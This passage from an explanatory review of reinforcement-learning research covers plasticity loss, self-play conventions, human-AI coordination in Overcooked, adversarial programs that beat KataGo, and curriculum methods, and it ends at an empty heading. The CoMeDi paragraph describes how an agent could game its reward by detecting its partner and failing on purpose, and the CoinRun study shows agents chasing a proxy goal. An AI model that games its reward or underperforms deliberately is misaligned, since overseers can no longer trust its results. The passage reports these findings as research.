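Change can also do damage, especially if it is abrupt. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) had a small network memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly gave it new random labels. With sudden switches, its accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When the old labels faded out and the new ones faded in over many small steps, accuracy stayed close to perfect. Liu and Mou argue that a good set of weights for one task remains nearly right after a small change,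 so training can follow the solution as it moves. A sudden switch can leave the weights in a region where training finds only poor solutions. Trained agents can therefore benefit from gradual change for a reason unrelated to survival.

Random variation within a stable environment has mixed effects. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to simulated robots' observations or actions, keeping its level constant throughout each run. The noise could speed up the loss of learning plasticity on harder tasks but help preserve plasticity on easier ones. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps improved results on the two harder tasks. In the most difficult settings, however, agents failed mainly because their estimates of future reward grew out of control early on.

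Together, these experiments suggest that long training is enough to cause the loss, and that abrupt changes can bring it on sooner. They support the part of the claim that a long stable period can make later adaptation harder, but not the idea that repeated shocks would fix the problem.

The remedies that work best act on the network itself. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that language models gained more from later training if their initial training used stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small. Some of these models performed worse than others after initial training but better after later training. A developer who picks the model with the best initial score can therefore end up with the less adaptable one, as happens with greedy selection. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports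 that raising the learning rate again after it has fallen can restore many of the conditions that let a network learn useful new features early in training.

### Frozen and still-learning populations after a shock

Testing the claim directly would mean training some populations under constant conditions and others under changing ones, giving them all the same shock, and tracking their recovery. The population-based experiments described above do not do this because their task never changes. The closest other experiments use single networks that keep learning.

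The experiment on an ant with changing friction comes closest to a test of shock and recovery. With the better learning algorithms, the ant's performance dropped at each change, then recovered as it learned a new way of walking. But every ant went through the same series of changes, so we cannot tell whether ants with a more stable past would have recovered more slowly. The Vietnamese test does compare a constant history with a changing one, but it measures how quickly a model learns something new, not how much of its old performance it loses.

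What a population can do after a shock depends on whether it is still training. If the developers have frozen the weights, they can only try out the agents they already have and keep the one that copes best, much as a population of organisms can draw on its standing variation. Suppose that each founding line has a 10% chance of including an agent that copes with the new conditions, and that these chances are independent. With *k* lines left, the chance that at least one copes is

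1 − 0.9ᵏ

This is 88% with 20 lines, 34% with four and 10% with one. In the worked example, it would have fallen from 88% to 10% in six rounds. The real difference is probably smaller. Agents that trained on the same task are likely to share some weaknesses, which lowers the 88% figure, and descendants of one ancestor become less alike as they train, which raises the 10% figure.

A population that is still training can also learn, and each improvement can spread by copying, so lost diversity matters less and settings such as the learning rate matter more. Suppose the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its original value during a long stable period. Each time the program copies an agent, it can raise the rate by at most 20%, so restoring the original rate would take 13 increases in a row, or 130 million steps if comparisons take place every 10 million steps. Greedy selection might speed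 up this part of the recovery, because agents with higher learning rates would probably improve faster just after the shock and so be copied more often. A program that also resamples some settings from the original range, as one version by Jaderberg and colleagues does, could restore a high rate in a single step.

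## Agents trained with fixed partners and opponents

A new partner can be a sudden shift for a trained agent even if the task stays the same. Researchers can measure the effect with cross-play, in which they swap members between separately trained teams and see how far the score falls.

### How a private convention forms

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses *convention* to mean a set of strategies that work well together. For example, if all drivers keep to the right, they avoid collisions even if they don't know where the others are going. Keeping to the left would work just as well if everyone did it.

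Self-play can produce a convention from a tiny accidental difference. Suppose that two agents, red and blue, each go up or down, and that both get 1 point if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. If blue goes up with probability *q*, red earns 1 − *q* on average by going up and *q* by going down. The advantage of going up is

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

The same formula gives blue's advantage, with red's probability in place of *q*. Suppose each agent adds a quarter of its advantage to its probability of going up in every round of training. Red starts at exactly 50%, and blue starts at 48% because of its random starting weights.

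| Round | Red goes up | Blue goes up | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 58% | 42% | 0.51 |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | 0.63 |
| 9 | 88% | 12% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

If blue had started at 52%, the pair would have settled on the opposite convention and scored just as well. Once the pair has settled, neither agent can gain by changing alone.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, built a small game of this kind. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares. They lose 1 point every step and gain 3 for each step they stand on different green squares. An episode lasts 100 steps and reaching a square takes three, so a pair that trained together can earn −3 + 97 × 2 = 191 points. If red and blue come from teams with opposite conventions about who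 takes which square, both walk to the same square and finish with −100. If half of all teams use each convention, the average score with a stranger is 45.5.

An agent that waited one step to see where its partner was going could earn 188 points with either kind of partner. But in self-play the partner always goes the same way, so waiting only lowers the agent's score by 3 points. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks lost some abilities that they no longer used, but an agent trained in self-play may never learn to watch its partner.

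### What strangers cost

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure the damage. They repeated the same training several times from different random starting points, then let the first player from one run play with the second player from another. If *D* is the average reward of players that trained together and *O* the average reward of players from different runs, the share lost is

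(D − O) / D

The researchers called this problem *joint-policy correlation*, meaning that each player's policy fits the policy of the player it trained with. In one of their games, laser tag, players score by hitting each other with a light beam, and the researchers added up both players' points. Pairs of strangers scored 34% less than pairs that had trained together on a small map and 72% less on a larger one, although all the players had trained with the same algorithm under identical conditions. The loss was only 0.3% in a game about collecting apples and 2.2% in one about walking to a destination, because players in those games hardly needed to take account of each other.

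To reduce the problem, Lanctot and colleagues trained players in a series of levels. Players at the lowest level act at random, and those at each higher level train with a mixture of players from the levels below. The table gives the average reward for both methods.

| Game | Ordinary training, same run | Ordinary training, stranger | Ten levels, same run | Ten levels, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
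| Laser tag, small map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 28.2 | 26.6 |
| Laser tag, larger map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 18.7 | 15.9 |
| Collecting apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 139.7 | 138.7 |
| Walking to a destination | 108.7 | 106.3 | 90.2 | 91.5 |

In laser tag, training with a mixture lowered the reward with familiar partners by about 7% and nearly tripled the reward with strangers on the larger map. In the other two games, it lowered the reward with familiar partners by 5% and 17%, and the reward with strangers also fell. As with the tolerance curves, generalists do worse than specialists in familiar conditions, whether or not those conditions ever change.

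### Cooking with people

Among the partners an agent has not trained with, people matter most to developers. To test agents with people, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) created a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen and get the same reward. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it.

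Carroll and colleagues trained separate agents for each of five kitchens. Agents trained only with themselves scored very well together but much worse with a program that imitated human players. Agents trained with a different imitation of human players did much better with that program. The pattern was the same when 60 people played with the agents, but the difference was smaller. The researchers think that people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted to them, which the program could not do.

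Some of these habits were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, so an agent would wait there for soup while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Agents from population-based training had trained with other members of their population, but they failed with people in much the same way as self-play agents. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, explain that agents that share a reward and train with one another tend to end up playing alike. If all 32 agents in a population walk clockwise, none of them gets practice with a partner that walks the other way.

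Strouse and colleagues therefore developed *Fictitious Co-Play*, which first trains 32 self-play agents separately so that they can arrive at different conventions. It saves each agent at three stages: before any training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. A new agent then trains with all 96 saved versions. These are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them and cannot teach them its own conventions.

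To find out which kind of variety helped, the researchers left out the past versions or gave the partners different kinds of neural network. The table shows the average number of soups the agents delivered with partners they had not trained with.

| New partner | Full method | Without past versions | Past versions and varied networks | Varied networks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
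| Skilled self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without past versions in training, agents made less than half as many deliveries when paired with the imitation of human players. Agents therefore needed partners of varied skill, and training with 32 experts was not a substitute. The comparison in the last row favors the full method, which had already trained with similar untrained agents, but that does not explain its gain with skilled partners. In an online study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored higher than agents trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play. The participants also preferred them as partners.

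Fictitious Co-Play still prepares an agent only for the strategies that self-play finds. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup. The self-play agents all learn to make onion soup, so a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with them spoils the tomato soup of a person who dislikes onions.

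Another approach rewards partners for being different from one another. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, which trains partners one after another and rewards each for playing well with itself but badly with the earlier ones. A partner could exploit this reward by detecting when it is not playing with itself and then failing on purpose. To prevent this, some training games begin with the new partner playing alongside an earlier one, and then the new partner takes over both roles and must still play well from there. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four methods whose average score exceeded that of an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

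### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results, that the imitation of human players helped only because it behaved more randomly than a self-play agent and so led the agents into a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training one agent to work in arbitrary kitchens and seeing whether it has to learn more general ways of coordinating.

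Jha and colleagues ran this test six years later, with a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different usable kitchens. Their method, *Cross-Environment Cooperation*, trains an agent only with copies of itself, as in ordinary self-play, but keeps changing the kitchen. A rule such as "keep out of the other cook's way" works in nearly all of these kitchens, unlike "walk to the third square from the left", which is useless in most of them. Agents from separate runs therefore have a better chance of learning compatible rules.

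In the game with two green squares, the researchers trained agents with the squares and players in random positions, leaving out the original arrangement. In that arrangement, these agents scored 0.931 with strangers, where a perfect partner would score 0.955. Agents trained by self-play in the original arrangement did badly with strangers there. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better with strangers there but failed when the squares moved.

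In Overcooked, all the methods trained for 3 billion steps. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a stronger single-kitchen method, scored nothing in 100 new kitchens. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agents, which had trained in varied kitchens, could work in the new ones. They also did better with unfamiliar partners in Carroll's five kitchens, which their training had excluded. Eighty people then played with the agents in two of those five kitchens. Cross-Environment Cooperation significantly outscored Fictitious Co-Play but scored lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated it the more adaptable and less frustrating partner, and it collided with them less often.

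In a further experiment, Jha and colleagues took an agent trained in varied kitchens and trained copies of it for another 100 million steps, about 3% of the original amount, in a single kitchen each. The copies became better at working with unfamiliar partners in that kitchen, even though they had practised only with themselves, but they became worse in new kitchens. Training in a single kitchen made the copies less general, while training with a constant partner did no visible harm after such varied training.

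Varied surroundings don't always prevent private conventions, however. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a task in which two agents earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained in self-play with changing goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. One possible reason is that some arbitrary rules, such as taking the goal nearer the first agent or the one nearer the top, work wherever the goals are. In the game with green squares, the agents have to separate, and both may more often infer the same solution from their positions.

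Zhang and colleagues varied both partners and surroundings during training. They trained a set of self-play agents, saved them at different stages, and trained a new agent with all of them, changing the surroundings in both steps. With a new partner and new goal positions, this agent scored about twice as much as the one trained with varied surroundings but not varied partners. When 73 people played Overcooked with six kinds of agent, this kind scored highest in both kitchens tested.

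Jha and colleagues had also tried combining the two kinds of variety, without good results. Zhang and colleagues added a second learning task in which the agent predicts what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which it can do accurately only by anticipating its partner's actions. Without this task, the agent performed clearly worse with strangers, so more variety helped only once the agent had a way to learn from it.

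### How varied a pool must be

Because averages can hide complete failures, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, also measured how well agents did with their worst partner. They asked a language model to describe different ways of playing a game, such as specializing in carrying onions to the pot, and then to write a program for each. They trained a new agent with these programs as partners and, for comparison, trained others with partners from self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or CoMeDi. The self-play agents here had several training partners, not just their own copies. Every agent then played with four scripted partners that it had not encountered in training.

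The table gives the average reward with the worst of the four partners in each of five runs.

| Training partners | Meeting at a landmark | Collecting food | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| Self-play agents | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |

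In two games, agents trained with self-play partners earned nothing with their worst partner. In the other two, all the methods coped to some extent, and the differences between them were smaller. The new method's Overcooked result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6.

The landmark game shows why a pool of self-play partners may be inadequate. Two players have to meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Four self-play partners covered only 2.8 of the landmarks on average, and in one run all four had settled on the same one. Teiletche and colleagues describe this as a collapse of variety, but chance alone would produce almost the same number. If each of *n* partners picks one of four landmarks at random, the expected number of landmarks covered is

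4 · (1 − 0.75ⁿ)

This is 2.7 for four partners, 3.9 for twelve, and almost four for 32. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 separate partners, whereas the version of Fictitious Co-Play in this comparison had four, each saved at three stages of training. Past versions add different levels of skill but not necessarily new conventions, so the comparison tested the idea under harder conditions than the original method would have faced.

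In Overcooked, the self-play partners had a more basic weakness. They spent most of their time carrying onions, and serving made up 0% of their actions after rounding to a whole number. Agents that trained with them had little reason to learn to carry onions. These agents earned 242 points on average with a new partner that loaded and started the pot, but none with one that only fetched dishes and served. The failures came from training with partners that did only part of the job, and better-trained self-play partners might have prevented some of them.

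The researchers also varied the number of distinct partners while keeping the amount of training constant. With one or two, every agent failed completely with at least one of the four test partners. With three or more, the worst result improved sharply, reaching an average of up to 39 points, while the gain in average reward levelled off after four. This is the study's best evidence that variety itself helps, since the partners all came from the same source. But the training and test partners were all scripted programs rather than people.

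### When more partners do not help

A larger pool also makes the learning problem harder. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show this with a signaling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob can guess the number or pass. He gets 1 point for a right guess, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for passing, and then learns the right answer.

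Each pair that trains together can develop its own code, and there are 24 codes that give every number a different signal. A pair with a shared code can earn all 16 points. If Bob meets an Alice with a randomly chosen code and keeps using his own, he will on average be right a quarter of the time and score −8, which is worse than always passing. A Bob who passed whenever he saw a new signal and remembered the answer would pass at most four times and earn at least 12 points.

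Training with many Alices did not reliably teach Bob to do this. As the pool grew, a single Bob tended to settle on one fixed policy that worked tolerably with most of them. Ni and colleagues got better results by sorting the Alices into groups, training a specialist for each group, and choosing between the specialists during play, so that the system as a whole behaves as a generalist.

The partners' inflexibility can also be a constant feature of training. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with frozen partners that mostly stick to one way of playing, so the agent learns to follow. Sriraman and colleagues point out that such an agent will follow a poor convention even if its partner could easily have switched to a better one. Their method includes partners that know several conventions but not all of them, so the agent has to find out which ones each partner can follow. They report that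 their agent is better than those trained with existing methods at finding the best convention its partner can follow.

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025), a study by a high-school student and a university researcher, raises the question of whether agents need varied training partners at all. In its task, drones chase moving targets and observers help them see the targets. In ordinary training, the four agents learned together, each with its own neural network. In the alternative, the researchers rotated teammates that had learned with three different algorithms. They then replaced one team member with an agent trained by a fourth algorithm.

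With the new teammate, the rotated agents averaged 174.5 points and the ordinary ones 129.4, with standard deviations of 180 and 154. LeRoy and Kolb concluded from the overlap between the standard deviations that the difference was not statistically significant, but they did not run a formal test. If we consider only the variation between episodes, about 110 episodes per method would be enough to distinguish a 45-point gap from chance, so the result does not show that the two methods are equally good. Rotation also required three times as much training in total.

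The ordinary agents' scores are more informative. They averaged 125.1 points with their familiar team and 129.4 with the new member, so the change did not measurably harm them. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that teammates that are still learning provide enough variety, because their behavior keeps changing. The task may also depend less on arbitrary agreements than Overcooked does, like the tasks with apples and destinations in the study by Lanctot and colleagues. And the change was mild, since three of the four team members stayed.

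There is little sound evidence on how groups of language-model agents cope with new partners or rules. In *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested related abilities in 41 open models released between 2023 and 2025. Across generations of Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters, accuracy on mathematics, programming and science questions rose from 23% to 64%, but accuracy on questions about coordination in four games stayed between 20% and 35% for most of that period. Each model answered written questions alone, so the results don't show whether a team that had worked together would fail with a new partner. The models are also no longer close to the best available.

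### Opponents that play strangely

Carroll and colleagues argue that unfamiliar opponents should cause an agent less trouble than unfamiliar partners. Suppose a program picks a move that earns 3 points if its opponent replies perfectly and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. An imperfect reply can then only help the program. In a cooperative game, it might pick a move that earns 8 points if its partner replies perfectly but only 1 if the partner makes a mistake. Self-play also provides more variety in competitive games. Jha and colleagues explain that each player gains by finding a weakness in the other, so neither can keep relying on the same strategy.

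The argument about mistakes depends on the program judging every position correctly. A self-play program learns to judge positions by playing against itself, and an opponent may steer it into positions that rarely came up in those games.

Poker experts measure this weakness as *exploitability*, the amount that an opponent could win with the best possible counter-strategy. Lanctot and colleagues compared their method with an older one, Neural Fictitious Self-Play, in a small six-card poker game. Their programs won more against a fixed set of opponents, but the older method eventually became less exploitable, so good results against a few opponents do not rule out a serious weakness.

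The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any human. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained other programs specifically to beat it, and these won nearly all their games against it, even though human amateurs could beat them. Their most successful trick was to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround it. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. A strong human amateur learned the trick and beat KataGo with it.

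In 2024, Tom Tseng, Gleave and others tried to fix the weakness. They trained Go programs on positions from such attacks, repeated the cycle of attack and defense several times, and tested a different kind of neural network. Some of these defenses worked against the known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat all of these programs.

These results do not quite show that a stable environment made KataGo fragile. Its training opponent kept getting stronger, so the environment was changing, but the changes followed KataGo's own progress and left some kinds of position almost unexplored. The attackers also had a great advantage over ordinary opponents, because they could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. KataGo remained superhuman against opponents that had not prepared in this way.

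Facing a growing set of opponents may give agents broader skill. In the 2026 paper *Digital Red Queen*, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues had a language model evolve programs for Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. In every round, the new program had to do well against all the earlier winners, so a trick that worked only against the latest one was not enough.

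Over many rounds of selection against a growing collection of opponents, the programs became better at fighting a set of human-written programs that had played no part in their evolution. Programs from separate runs also became more alike in their behavior, which suggests that facing many rivals favors some general strategies over tricks aimed at a particular opponent. However, the test used existing programs and did not include attackers trained to find the weaknesses of a finished program, the kind of opponent that defeated KataGo.

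## Training across varied environments and curricula

In the Core War experiment, each round added an opponent, changed which opponent was newest, and made the collection harder to beat. Training conditions can differ in the same three ways: how many an agent meets, how often they change, and what order they come in. An agent might practise in a thousand mazes that stay the same, in a single maze that changes every hour, or in mazes that get harder as it improves. People call all three "varied" training, but their effects differ.

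### Variety and frequency in evolved controllers

Researchers can use a classic balancing problem to separate variety from frequency. A cart on a short track carries two hinged poles, and its controller has to keep both poles up without running off the track. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, evolved neural networks to control the cart. They varied the slope and friction of the track, and the starting positions and speeds of the cart and poles.

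Each network went through a certain number of trials, each under different conditions. In some runs, the researchers kept the same list of conditions throughout. In others, they drew a new list every generation or every 100 generations. The number of trials therefore determines how varied the conditions are, and the interval between lists determines how often they change.

The researchers then tested the evolved networks in 1,000 new random conditions. The table gives the networks' average score (maximum 1,000) at the best settings they found for mutation and selection. A dash means the paper gives no score.

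| Trials per network | Same list throughout | New list every generation | New list every 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 130 | – |
| 25 | – | 710 | 760 |
| 50 | 646 | 699 | 745 |
| 200 | 659 | 617 | 679 |

Variety made by far the largest difference. With a fixed list of trials, going from one trial to 50 raised the score from 95 to 646. Adding more trials helped little, and with 300 the score fell to 626. Every run had the same total number of trials, so testing each network on more trials left fewer generations of evolution.

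Changing the list raised scores beyond what more trials could achieve. The best score was 659 with a constant list and 760 when the list changed every 100 generations. Populations that evolved under constant but varied conditions still reached 87% of the best score, so keeping conditions constant did much less harm than a lack of variety.

In a separate comparison with 50 trials per network, lists that changed every 10, 25, 50, 100 or 200 generations did about equally well, and better than lists that changed every generation or only every 500 generations or more. Frequent changes use up trials in this experiment, because the program has to retest the parents whenever the conditions change. But the 100-generation interval also did best when all populations evolved for 5,000 generations.

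Milano and colleagues think that a change of conditions lets new variants spread, while a stable period gives selection time to improve them. Networks changed most over time, in both genes and behavior, when the list changed every 100 generations, which is consistent with this explanation. Lineages that changed more also tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.5. That correlation doesn't prove the explanation, since successful adaptation is itself a kind of change.

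The result resembles the one from Avida, where switching every 30 generations produced the most evolvable programs. But those programs recovered from each switch through new mutations, whereas Milano's networks had to cope with new conditions without evolving further.

### The best frequency depends on the algorithm

Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, repeated the balancing experiment with five evolutionary algorithms and a longer second pole, which makes the task harder. Each network had 20 trials. The table shows the average score in new conditions, where 1 would mean the poles always stayed up.

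| Algorithm | Never changed | Every 100 generations | Every 25 | Every 10 | Every generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple evolution strategy | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| CMA-ES | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| xNES | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| sNES | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| NEAT | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The simple strategy, which resembles the one Milano and colleagues used, did best with moderate change, as did CMA-ES. sNES did best with change every generation. NEAT, which also evolves the structure of the network, did not benefit significantly from change at any frequency.

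One possible reason for these differences is that CMA-ES, xNES and sNES keep a probability distribution over networks rather than a population of individual networks. Every generation, they draw new networks from this distribution and shift it toward those that do well. Pagliuca and Nolfi suggest that this averages the effects of different conditions over many generations, so a single unusual generation does less damage. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because CMA-ES works this way and still did worse when conditions changed every generation.

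The choice of algorithm also mattered more than the schedule. xNES scored 0.52 under constant conditions, while the simple strategy reached only 0.34 on its best schedule. A population's fragility after a stable period can therefore depend as much on how selection works as on the stability.

### Variety in the features that matter

Video games that generate their own levels allow a similar test with modern reinforcement learning. In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 such games. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and in some games this gap closed only with about 10,000 training levels. In several games, adding levels beyond a certain number also improved scores on the training levels. In those games, agents trained on more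 levels therefore did no worse in familiar conditions, unlike the generalist with the wide tolerance curve.

Training on many levels may not prepare agents for a change in something that was the same in all of them. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which is normally at the far end. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many of these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still ran skilfully to the far end, often passing the coin on the way. The training levels had varied in almost everything except the coin's position, so in that respect the environment was stable. When the researchers also moved the coin in a few percent of the training levels, agents ignored it much less often.

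Developers use the same idea when they train a program in a simulator for use elsewhere. In *domain randomisation*, they randomly vary features of the simulator, such as the friction of a surface or the strength of a motor. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) made each simulated car's steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than the driving program commanded, without giving the program any information about the difference. They then tested the program in CARLA, a driving simulator where cars respond to the controls in more complicated ways. Programs trained without this variation made no meaningful progress there because they steered too much or too little. A small amount of variation was enough here because it affected the feature that differed between the two simulators.

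### When the order matters

Random variation is not enough if the target task is too hard to learn from scratch. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with a simulated two-legged walker that crosses courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

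POET starts with one walker on flat ground and repeats these steps:

1. It makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones whose walkers already score at least 200.
2. It keeps a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it at the outset, and it favors courses that differ most from earlier ones.
3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. It tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

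The first two steps create a curriculum, because new courses are always slightly beyond what the current walkers can do. The third step is ordinary training. The fourth lets walkers use a skill learned on one kind of course to solve a problem on another.

To test whether POET's process was necessary, Wang and colleagues used the same learning algorithm to train new walkers directly on courses that POET had generated and solved. The best of five walkers on each course scored 17.9 with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 with high stumps. These walkers had learned to move forward and stop before a difficult obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

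The researchers also tried a simpler curriculum that started walkers on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step toward the target course, with as much training as POET had needed to solve it. This often worked for the easiest of three grades of target but fell clearly short on the two harder ones. Gradual increases in an antibiotic helped bacteria because each intermediate dose favored a mutation that was useful later. But raising the difficulty directly toward the target did not always teach the walkers the skills they needed, and they learned some of these on other kinds of course. Wang and colleagues describe the transfers between courses as essential to POET's success.

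The comparison favors POET in one respect, because the targets were courses it had already solved. POET isn't designed to solve a particular course, and the comparison doesn't measure how often it would solve one that someone else chose. It produces a separate walker for each course. The experiment shows that varied training can produce specialists for very hard conditions, but not that any of them would withstand a sudden change.

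### Choosing levels by regret

Other methods train a single agent for all levels and try to choose the levels that will help it most. Choosing those with the lowest scores would not work, because the agent would spend its time on impossible ones. Many methods therefore use *regret*, the difference between the best possible result on a level and the agent's own result. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, define it as

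regret = U(π*) − U(π)

where *U* is the expected reward on that level (with later rewards counting for less), π is the agent's policy and π* is the best policy for that level. Suppose that an agent gets 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 otherwise, and that we can ignore how long it takes. Its expected reward is then its success rate, *p*.

| Maze | Best possible result | Agent's success rate | Regret | p(1 − p) |
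|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Half learned | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Nearly mastered | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Choosing levels by regret excludes the impossible maze and favors the hard one. The last column shows *learnability*, which is highest for levels the agent solves about half the time. It is lower for the hard maze, where the agent almost never succeeds and so rarely gets an example to learn from, and for the nearly mastered one, where the agent has little left to gain.

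PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates regret with a second agent. A learned level designer builds levels for both agents, and its reward is the second agent's score minus the first's. An impossible level gives it no reward, since both agents fail there. In theory, if neither side can improve any further, the first agent's worst regret over all levels is as low as it can be. Such an agent would have no badly neglected weakness on the levels the designer can build.

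ACCEL, from 2022, works more like POET. It stores levels with high estimated regret, makes small random changes to them, and stores the altered levels if their estimated regret is also high. As the agent improves, the levels tend to become more complex.

Regret has to be estimated when the best possible result on a level is unknown, as it usually is. One common estimate subtracts the agent's current predicted result from the best result it has ever had on that level. If an agent always solves a level but its predicted success rate is only 60%, the estimate is 0.4, although the true regret is zero. The agent then keeps practising a level it has already mastered.

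### Do these methods beat random sampling?

Rutherford and colleagues found that this error is common. They trained simulated robots to steer around obstacles using laser distance readings. These readings show only part of the surroundings, so the robots often misjudge their chances of success. One of the two usual estimates of regret was unrelated to learnability, and the other was only weakly related to it. Both gave high scores to many levels that the robots could already solve.

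With four robots moving at once, none of the existing methods did better than choosing levels at random. Rutherford and colleagues then tried a simpler method, in which their program regularly tests the robots on thousands of random levels and stores those with the highest learnability. Training uses a mixture of stored and new random levels. This method clearly beat both random sampling and the regret-based methods.

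With one robot, all the methods had similar average success on random levels and differed only on the hardest ones. To measure these differences, the researchers tested each trained robot on 10,000 solvable levels, then retested it on those where it had done worst. Without the retest, bad luck on some levels could make a robot's worst results look worse than they are. The learnability method did best on these difficult levels, both here and in a standard set of mazes.

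Regret itself seems to be a sound basis for choosing training levels. When the researchers used only solvable levels, the best possible success rate was 1, so they could calculate regret almost exactly. Training on high-regret levels then worked as well as their own method. But when they included impossible levels and used the failure rate as a substitute for regret, the agent spent too much time on those levels and did poorly.

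Later work has tried both remedies. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also finds the usual estimates inadequate and reports that a new estimate improved every regret-based method it was tested with. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead chooses levels by learnability, which in its basic form applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure. On current evidence, a good curriculum can make agents more robust than random variety does, but one based on a poor estimate may be no better.

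### Millions of generated tasks

DeepMind tested highly varied training in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates both the landscape and the rules of the game. In 2021, it reported that each agent in the final generation had trained on 3.4 million different tasks. The agents earned at least some reward on all but a handful of new tasks from the same generator, and those few were impossible even for people. They could also take part in hand-designed games kept out of training, such as hide and seek. However, earning some reward is a low standard, and every test used the same simulated physics and controls as the training.

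In 2023, DeepMind followed this with AdA, an agent with a memory of its recent attempts. Its weights stayed frozen during testing, but it could use this memory to get better at an unfamiliar task. On new tasks designed by hand, it improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players. It learned better when a curriculum selected its training tasks than when they were chosen at random. Training had given AdA a way to find an answer in each situation rather than a fixed answer for all of them, which in biological terms is closer to phenotypic plasticity than to broad tolerance.

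In Kinetix (2025), Michael Matthews and colleagues applied the same approach to simple simulated machines. They trained one agent on tens of millions of generated physics problems. Without further training, it then solved some problems designed by people. With a little extra training, it could also solve some problems that agents starting from scratch never learned to solve. A varied history can thus reduce the initial drop in performance after a change and speed up learning afterwards.

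### Driving learned from copies

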